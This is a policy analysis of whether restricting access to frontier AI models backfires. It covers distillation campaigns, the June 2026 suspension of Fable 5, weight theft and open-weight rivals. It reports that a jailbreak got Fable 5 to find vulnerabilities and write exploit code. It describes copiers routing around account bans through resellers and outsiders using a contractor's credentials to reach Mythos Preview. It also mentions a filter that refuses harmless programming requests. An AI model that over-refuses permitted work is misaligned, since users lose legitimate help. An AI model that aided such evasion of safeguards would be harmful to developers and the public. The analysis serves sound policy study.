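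The Chinese alternatives were available before the rule. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August, both accepted requests in Anthropic's format, so a customer could switch software written for Claude to either model with few changes. Both companies were evidently trying to win Claude's customers while many could still buy Claude.

According to the agencies' advisory, which gives rough dates, DeepSeek had started distilling by late 2024 and Moonshot by mid-2025. The advisory dates the campaigns by Alibaba and MiniMax to late 2025, StepFun's to between late 2025 and early 2026, and Z.ai's to mid-2026. These last four of the six campaigns appear in the record only after September 2025, which at first looks like a response to the rule.

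That reading is doubtful because, according to the agencies, StepFun distilled five GPT models as well as four Claude models, and the rule covered only Anthropic's models. If being excluded from Claude had set off the copying, StepFun would have had no obvious reason to copy GPT just as widely. A more likely cause is that American models became much better at long programming tasks in late 2025, which made them more valuable to distill. The dates may also reflect when investigators began to look.

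Providers also cut off access on a much smaller scale when they close individual accounts. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over direct API connections, cloud providers and resellers, and their software switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A cut-off may last only seconds for a laboratory with such a system.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

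The June 2026 order comes closest to an experiment because it was abrupt, was unrelated to distillation, and ended on a known date. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

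*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

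The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write the code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

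If those tests are right, the order did not reduce access to the ability that prompted it, because anyone who lost Fable 5 could get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can easily check the result. The government may also have worried that the jailbreak could unlock other abilities, though Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none unique to Mythos-class models.

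Anthropic has since proposed that developers score jailbreaks partly by "capability gain", meaning how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what they could do with existing tools. Governments could apply the same test to access restrictions. On Anthropic's evidence, this restriction would have scored close to zero for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, though it might have scored higher for the model's other abilities.

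The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about eighteen days offline. In exchange, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also offered the government earlier access to new models and more help with testing. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

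There is little public information on what users did during the suspension, and nobody has published figures for customers who left. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that might call the suspended models, and warned that a replacement could need its own legal and technical review. For a company facing that work, waiting out a short suspension may be cheaper than switching.

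Some people seem to have drawn the lesson that RUSI predicted. When Moonshot released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3, in late July, the head of the North American start-up OsmanticAI called it a "local Fable 5" and urged people to download it so that nobody could take it away. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放，海外开发者称其为“本地版Fable 5”*, which reported the comment, also says that K3 cost less than a tenth as much to use as Fable 5. One post can't show how many downloads were driven by fear of another cut-off and how many by the price.

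The reversal also had a drawback, since Anthropic says the new filter flags harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. Users who get too many refusals may also turn to open models. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, describes posts claiming that K3 had completed a defensive security task that Fable and OpenAI's Sol both refused. The people who made that comparison had lawful access to the American models. This is slight evidence that users switch when a model refuses their requests as well as when they are denied access to it. The more users switch because of refusals, the weaker the case that denying access backfires.

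Anthropic could learn much more from its logs by comparing the campaigns it has already identified over three periods: 9 to 12 June, the eighteen days offline, and the weeks afterwards. If the copiers sent their questions to Opus instead during the outage, total volume would hardly have changed. The published totals for Alibaba fit that pattern, since its average pace from 6 June to the end of July, which includes the outage, was more than three times its spring pace. But those totals aren't broken down by day or by Claude model.

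### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Fable 5?

Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, Moonshot announced K3, and a dispute began over whether the company had distilled Fable 5 to build it. The dispute is mostly about dates. The last column of this table gives the approximate number of days Fable 5 had been publicly available by each date, excluding the outage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days Fable 5 had been public |
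|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws it from everyone | 3 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores it | 3 |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 | 18 |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot | 24 |
| 23 July | A Moonshot employee replies | 25 |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights | 29 |

Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models on a large scale, including Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he gave no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it. The agencies' September advisory repeated the claim, also without evidence.

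Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked in reply that if Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in fifteen days, which would be a world record (quoted in Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian's dates leave out the three days in June when Fable 5 was also public. K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5's first release, and Fable 5 was online for about half of that time.

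Nathan Lambert bases his objection on the model's quality rather than on timing. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written just after the launch, he argues that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Moonshot said that changes to K3's design and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. Lambert traces one of those changes, a more efficient way of handling long texts, through published research going back to 2024. Moonshot could not have got such a design by copying Claude's answers.

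#### What could happen in the last few weeks

Xian is right that Moonshot must have begun pre-training K3 well before 9 June, because a model of that size takes a long time to pre-train. But Moonshot could still have used data distilled after that date, since developers add most distilled data after pre-training, and that stage can be short.

A rough calculation shows how short. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is about

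6 × (active parameters) × (tokens)

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Epoch AI's estimate of the data a copier would need was about 4 billion tokens. One pass over that much text would take 6 × 104 billion × 4 billion, or roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed could finish in less than two hours. Even if Moonshot's training were ten times less efficient, it would take less than a day.

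Collecting the data may not have taken long either. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges with Moonshot between May and July, an average of about 250,000 a day. Lambert's estimate for the earlier campaigns implies 9,000 to 24,000 tokens per exchange, which would be 2 billion to 6 billion tokens a day. Much of that was probably repetition. If only a tenth was useful, Moonshot would have needed one to two and a half weeks to collect 4 billion useful tokens, assuming it sent all its questions to Fable.

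MiniMax moved much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day, before releasing the model it was training, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A laboratory that already had accounts, prompts and filtering software could have switched to Fable just as quickly on 9 June or 1 July. It would still have had to test the resulting model before launch, so data from June and the first days of July are more plausible sources than anything later.

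#### Signs in the model itself

So the dates permit a late contribution from Fable 5, but they don't show that there was one. According to the LessWrong essay, distillation from Claude, probably mainly from Fable, is "clearly part of the story" but far from all of it. K3's later training seemed closer to the frontier than its pre-training, which is what late distillation would produce. K3 also sometimes identifies itself as Claude.

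Neither sign is specific to Fable. Anthropic says Moonshot also distilled Opus, and training on Opus's answers would have the same two effects. A model can also learn to call itself Claude from text that others have published.

K3's reported weakness at cybersecurity is a more specific clue. Fable 5 refuses many security questions, so a model trained on its answers might be good at programming but unusually poor at finding flaws in programs. The essay presents this idea as interesting but says the evidence conflicts, because one private security benchmark placed K3 level with GPT-5.5. Results in biology also count against the idea. K3 beat both Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology, but Fable refused most of the questions, so Moonshot can hardly have copied much of that ability directly from Fable.

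K3's overall score doesn't need a special explanation either. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, a preliminary unofficial estimate put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If a few weeks of Fable's answers had greatly improved K3, its score should have been above the trend. This is evidence against a large effect from Fable, but it is only weak evidence about Claude in general, because earlier distillation may have contributed to the trend itself.

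On the public evidence, Moonshot very probably trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, may have included some of Fable's, and would have had a similar model without them. The agencies may know more, but their account of DeepSeek contains impossible dates, which is a reason not to accept their claims without evidence.

The dispute is also weaker evidence about the effects of denying access than either side's rhetoric suggests. Anthropic barred Moonshot from Fable 5 on every day in the table, so Moonshot's legal position did not change on 12 June or 1 July. The order did cut off the supply of Fable to resellers and their customers for about half the period before K3's launch, but it left Opus online, and Moonshot launched a very strong model anyway.

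### Developers that nobody shut out

All the Chinese laboratories in the disclosures lacked lawful access, so they should be compared with developers that had it. Some of those developers distilled too. Besides Musk's admission about xAI, a well-documented early case is Alpaca, a model that Stanford University researchers trained in 2023 on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. Generating the examples through an ordinary API account cost less than $500. The researchers disclosed their method. They forbade commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from building competing models.

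Sorting the known cases by the developer's access and the kind of teacher gives at least one example of each combination:

| | Closed teacher | Open-weight teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Developer free to buy the leading American models | xAI and Stanford, from OpenAI's models | Thinking Machines, from Kimi K2.5 |
| Developer shut out of them | Alibaba and Moonshot, from Claude | Moonshot, from gpt-oss-20b |

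Distillation therefore happens even where developers haven't been denied access. It could still be more common or more intense among those who have, but the table can't show whether it is, because it contains only disclosed cases.

The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that shows its full reasoning. Moonshot could run it on its own computers without an account or a disguise, so the list covers both permitted and unauthorised copying. Moonshot was apparently not satisfied with a free, lawful teacher, since the list also includes Claude, Gemini and the larger GPT models. Offering excluded developers a weaker model may therefore do little to reduce their demand for stronger ones.

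American companies have also lost access to Claude, but they reacted differently. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to the coding start-up Windsurf with a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other hosts and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude after another company, Cognition, bought it in July.

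In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to *Wired*, Anthropic complained that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard industry practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

No one has publicly accused Windsurf or OpenAI of using false accounts to regain access. Alibaba, by contrast, moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic closed the first. Windsurf and OpenAI probably behaved differently because they had lawful substitutes and faced legal risk in American courts. OpenAI also had its own frontier models, so it needed Claude much less than a laboratory six months behind would. Two companies are far too few to support an estimate, but they suggest that a company's response to a cut-off depends heavily on its alternatives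 and on what it risks by cheating.

### What happened when television programmes left iTunes

Research on piracy has comparison groups, which the AI cases lack. In December 2007 the American network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes store, while other networks' programmes stayed on sale. *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010) compared how piracy changed for NBC's programmes and for the other networks' programmes.

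Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% relative to the others, or about 48,000 extra downloads a day. That was roughly twice as many episodes as people had been buying on iTunes before the withdrawal. Viewers apparently had to put effort into learning how to pirate, and once they had, they downloaded more than they used to buy. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy fell by a smaller amount, which could easily have been due to chance.

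Both findings could plausibly apply to the market for blocked models. A Chinese programmer who has found a reliable reseller and learned how to pay it may use far more tokens than before, at a seventh of the official price. If Anthropic then opened its service to China, that programmer would have little reason to leave the reseller. The effects of a block could therefore outlast it, and the full damage might not appear until long after the cut-off.

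But an increase of 11.4% also means that only about one in ten of the later downloads happened because of the withdrawal. Attributing all of NBC's pirated downloads in early 2008 to the missing iTunes listings would exaggerate the withdrawal's effect about tenfold. Counts of distillation exchanges and resellers' transactions could overstate the effect of access restrictions in the same way.

Price also mattered. Some of the same researchers later found that piracy of ABC's programmes fell by about a fifth after the network added them to Hulu, where people could watch free with advertisements. Returning programmes to a paid shop had shown no clear effect. This suggests that a cheap or free legal AI service would draw more customers away from resellers than lifting a regional block would.

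*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), also led by Danaher, examined British court orders that made internet providers block piracy sites. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked in 2012, its users moved to other pirate sites and did not use lawful services more. When 19 sites were blocked in 2013 and 53 in 2014, people pirated less and used paid streaming services more. A developer that shuts one transfer station at a time should probably expect its users to move to others, as The Pirate Bay's users did. The results of the larger blocks depended on people having a lawful service to turn to, which users in a blocked country don't have.

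The parallel fits ordinary users much better than rival laboratories, since lawful sales would not include the right to train on the model's answers. Nobody has run a comparable study of AI. If researchers could get the records, they could use the June outage for one by comparing resellers' sales of Fable with their sales of GPT models before and after it.

### Chip controls and Chinese substitutes

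Export controls on advanced chips are a closer parallel for laboratories, because they deny Chinese companies an input for building models. The United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies have since developed substitutes. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced chip made in China. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Wallstreetcn reported that Huawei's AI processors could already run the model.

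It is harder to tell whether the controls sped this up, because China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014, long before the main controls. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues found that American suppliers hit by the controls became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers and did not make up for them with new customers elsewhere. These suppliers also lost an average of about $857 million each in market value. The researchers pointed to evidence that China had responded by innovating more at home and buying more from non-American firms.

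That is fairly good evidence that cutting off access moves demand to substitutes. But it seems very unlikely that China has so far ended up with more computing power than it would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. A control can speed up a rival industry and still leave that industry's customers worse off for years. For safety, the length of that delay matters as much as the substitute that eventually appears.

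It is hard to tell whether Moonshot built K3 by adapting to chip restrictions or by evading them. K3's efficient design looks like what a company short of chips would develop, and Lambert considers efficiency one of the Chinese laboratories' main strengths. But Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips, or which kind, it used for K3's main pre-training, according to Wallstreetcn. If Kratsios is right, access to better hardware explains some of what looks like ingenuity under scarcity.

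Lost access to a model is also quicker to replace than lost access to a chip. A country needs factories, machines and years of practice to replace a chip, while a laboratory that loses one model can query another the same afternoon and keep the answers it has already collected. Access rules are therefore likely to delay a rival for less time than chip controls do, and the experience with chips is a poor guide to how long that delay would last.

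## Theft of weights, secrets and restricted access

A laboratory that can no longer query a model could try to steal it. Theft prompted by restrictions could do far more damage than a busier resale market. So far, people have stolen AI companies' secrets and apparently got into a model reserved for vetted users, but nobody is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

### What a thief gains that a distiller does not

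Weight theft produces the whole model. Toner told the Senate that a thief gets its capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A distiller gets only the skills it thought to ask about. (Parameter extraction, which recovered one layer of some older models, gets nowhere near either.)

Someone who steals a model's weights faces no query limits or monitoring and can train away the refusals. Theft would therefore defeat tiered access. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who stole the weights of the public version would also have the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

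A stolen model would also be ideal for distillation, because the thief could train a smaller model on its full reasoning traces and the probability it assigns to every token. Developers of closed models hide this information from outsiders.

Running the stolen model is harder. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. Holding three terabytes would take all the memory of about 38 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. A state or a rival laboratory could manage that easily, but a lone fraudster probably could not. The stolen copy also misses any later improvements, which matters when new models arrive every few months.

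### The known cases

The table covers the best-documented incidents, including two leaks of weights that developers had already shared with outsiders.

| Date | Target | Who did it | What they got | What they are not known to have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Linwei Ding, an employee | Secrets about AI chips and data centres | Model weights |
| Early 2023 | Meta | Unidentified | Weights of LLaMA, shared with approved researchers | — |
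| 2023 | OpenAI | An outside hacker | Internal discussions of its technology | Model weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A customer's employee | Compressed weights of an older model | Newer models |
| Spring 2026 | Mercor, a training-data supplier | Hackers | Four terabytes of data | Model weights |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a vendor | Members of an online forum | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | Model weights |
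| September 2026 | OpenAI | An employee, allegedly | A hidden recorder in a meeting room | Weights, source code, customer data |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Cathedral, a security start-up | Staff messages, salaries, meeting transcripts | Weights, source code, users' chats |

#### Stolen secrets

The clearest conviction is Ding's. In March 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced four trade-secret charges against him in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleging that he had moved Google's files to a personal account and secretly worked for two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. Much of what he took concerned Google's own AI chips. Hurel and colleagues found too little public detail to tell whether the theft helped anyone rebuild a model.

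Restrictions on models cannot explain this theft. Ding started taking files in 2022, three years before Anthropic's ownership rule. Lawful access to every American model would not have given his Chinese employers what he took, because a chatbot's answers don't contain Google's chip designs.

The 2023 hacker at OpenAI took what Toner calls algorithmic secrets rather than a model. These are ideas about how to design and train models. They may fit in a single sentence and often sit in a company's messaging system, so a company can guard its weights well and still lose much of the knowledge behind them.

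#### The recorder at OpenAI

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television on 30 September 2026. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

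Prosecutors have charged Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). His lawyer's motion for release argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, but prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

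This would be a poor example of theft caused by exclusion even if the prosecutors' suspicions are right. Saudi Arabia is not among the countries that American developers block, and a bug in an executive meeting room picks up plans and secrets, which no customer can buy.

#### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Cathedral used AI agents to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's defences. The agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under twelve hours through flaws in other companies' software, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The data they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays the Washington Post. Anthropic said that the exposure was limited to IT, sales and personnel systems, that its monitoring had detected some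 of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security.

Cathedral was not an excluded actor looking for a model, so its motives are not evidence of whether restrictions push excluded actors toward theft. The intrusion does give a rough measure of difficulty. A start-up got into a frontier developer's internal messages in half a day, and the OpenAI hacker found secrets in such messages in 2023. Anthropic's weights, however, may be far better protected than its sales software.

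#### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The case most relevant to access restrictions occurred in April 2026. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing. About two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a group from an online forum had been using it since its release. SiliconANGLE (2026) says the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and inferred the model's location from details exposed in the Mercor breach. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when the story came out, but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

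Anthropic has not confirmed all of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and that it saw no indication the activity had spread beyond the vendor. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

Tom's Hardware traces the Mercor breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between AI models. Neither company was a Glasswing partner, yet the Mercor breach helped outsiders find a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

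Restricting access probably caused this intrusion. People who wanted to try an unreleased model would have had no reason to use a contractor's credentials if they could have opened an account. But they gained only the use of a model that Anthropic still controlled, not its weights, so the company could cut them off once it knew. The harm seems to have been small, mostly because of who the intruders happened to be.

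### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. The nearest cases are leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

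Both developers had given outsiders the model weights, which Anthropic does not do for its Glasswing partners. The leaks are good evidence that vetting recipients doesn't keep weights secret for long, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to steal weights from a developer's own servers.

The lack of reports of other thefts is only moderately reassuring, because a spy agency that stole a model would keep quiet about it and the victim might never notice. Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose little about security incidents and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them. The size of a frontier model's weights also offers little protection, since the hackers who breached Mercor stole four terabytes, which is roughly as much data.

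### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for judging how well weights are protected. It lists 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
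| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that developers could make many improvements immediately, but that nobody could yet reach SL5, which would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

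Companies seldom say where they fall on RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard should protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That standard is close to SL3, though SL3 also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends SL2 for models with certain dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but these are targets, not levels it reports having reached. OpenAI's framework from the same year describes its controls without using RAND's levels.

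None of the three claimed in those documents that it could stop a determined state. They have probably improved since, and Dario Amodei gave better security as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next model in November 2026. But states are the excluded actors best able to steal weights, so restrictions could do serious harm if they make states try harder.

### Does closing one route open the other?

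If well-guarded weights make distillation the easier path, as the argument from CNAS implies, closing off distillation could make theft more attractive.

A simple calculation shows when it would. Let *W* be the value of the stolen weights to an actor, *D* the value of what it can get by distilling, *p* the chance that a theft succeeds, and *C* its cost, including any punishment. If the weights would make the distilled data redundant, theft is worth attempting when

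*p* × (*W* − *D*) > *C*

With invented values of 100 for *W*, 30 for *D*, 10% for *p* and 8 for *C*, the expected gain from theft while distillation is available is 0.1 × (100 − 30) = 7, which is less than the cost of 8. If the developer stops distillation completely, the expected gain rises to 10 and theft becomes worthwhile. If better security then cuts the chance of success to 5%, the expected gain falls to 5 and theft is no longer worthwhile.

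Blocking distillation adds *p* × *D* to the expected gain from theft. *D*, and with it the extra temptation to steal, is fairly small if Toner is right that distillation is not the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and large if the US agencies are right that it is the core of their progress. The more important someone thinks distillation is, the more reason they have to worry that blocking it will encourage theft.

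However, there are good reasons to doubt that many copiers would turn to theft. CNAS itself lists industrial espionage alongside distillation and chip smuggling as things China is already doing, so espionage may not depend on distillation failing. Theft can also complement distillation, since a stolen training method can help a laboratory make better use of distilled data. And a copier blocked from one model can more easily switch to another than steal, as Zhipu did when it gave up on distilling Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to less protected models. Theft should become much more tempting only if all the models worth distilling are restricted at once.

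Lack of skill and the risk of prison probably deter laboratories from theft more than cost does. RAND puts the budget for a routine state operation at $10 million, less than the $50 million that 400 billion tokens would cost at Mythos Preview's price. But few companies have the skills of a state agency, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government can bring a long prison sentence. Buying tokens through a reseller has so far brought almost no penalty.

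Opening access would not remove the motive for theft either. A military that wants a model without refusals or monitoring would still want the weights even if it could buy an ordinary account, and so would a laboratory that wants full reasoning traces. Lawful access would mainly satisfy people like the forum members, who are the least dangerous of the likely intruders.

### Fewer accounts, more valuable targets

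Limiting a model to a few vetted partners makes it harder for copiers to hide among other users, but it also makes each account more valuable to steal. A partner's login may give access to abilities that public accounts lack, and partners that use the model to find software flaws will hold lists of unpatched flaws.

The risk of unauthorised access also grows with the number of partners. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of losing control of its credentials, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one loses control is about 39%. With 200, roughly the size Glasswing reached in June, it is about 87%. Contractors raise the risk further, and the forum group reportedly got in with a contractor's credentials. A developer should therefore expect some unauthorised use of a vetted-only model and plan to detect it quickly. The Mythos case is discouraging about detection,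 because the group had reportedly used the model for about two weeks when the news broke.

Hurel and colleagues list stolen credentials and access that continues after it is needed among the risks of letting outsiders test models. Developers could reduce both risks by having evaluators work on the developer's own machines and by ending their access when the test ends. Excluding outside evaluators would remove these risks, but developers would lose the people most likely to find a dangerous fault.

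### How little a handful of cases can show

These incidents show that insiders steal AI secrets, that suppliers are a weak point, and that unvetted people can still gain access to a model limited to vetted users. They can't show whether restrictions have made theft more common, because several began before the main restrictions and only the Mythos intrusion has an obvious link to a restriction.

The lack of any known weight theft is weak evidence about whether theft has become more common. If thieves took a frontier model's weights once every two years on average, at random times, and every theft became public, there would still be a 54% chance of seeing none in the fifteen months since Anthropic's ownership rule. If the rule had doubled the rate to once a year, the chance would be 29%. Comparing developers' records of attempted intrusions before and after a restriction would be a much better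 test, because attempts are more frequent than successes.

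## Open-weight substitutes and their safeguards

People who are denied access to restricted models and want model weights don't need to steal them, because several developers release strong models for free. The effect on safety depends on how far the free models trail the restricted ones, and on whether their safeguards still work when someone other than the developer runs them.

### How far behind the open models are

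The gap between open and closed models is usually measured by taking an open model's score on the day its weights come out and finding the first day a closed model scored as well. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

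Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. The average gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, runs its own tests. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it combined 15 benchmarks and 35 models using a formula from educational testing:

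chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Estimating θ and δ together puts models on one scale even if they took partly different tests. On CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points ahead solves ten out of eleven.

By this method, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December and, in cybersecurity, with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall.

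In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated attacks on whole computer networks. The open models it tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier, and those of 2026 were four to seven months behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a similar cyber lag in *The Epoch Brief* for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, but warned that some scores come from only a few tests.

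| Measured by | Skill | Open model | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open models since January 2026 | — | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
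| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, while CAISI, using a programming test it keeps private, found it well below even Opus 4.6's. Clark (2026), who co-founded Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on benchmarks. The shortest lags in the table therefore probably understate slightly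 how far behind the open models are.

Raschka's measure also ignores closed models that the public can't use, and those matter most here. On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners but withheld it from the public. It scores 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index. More than six months later, in mid-October, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, scored 160. This is fairly good evidence that the restriction gave defenders a head start over anyone relying on open-weight models. But the margin in ability was small, since GPT-5.5 scored 162 and had been on general sale since April.

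### What the gap means for particular tasks

A lag in months is a poor guide to whether a weaker model is good enough for a given job. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 range from equal to the best closed models to far below them:

| Test (% score) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
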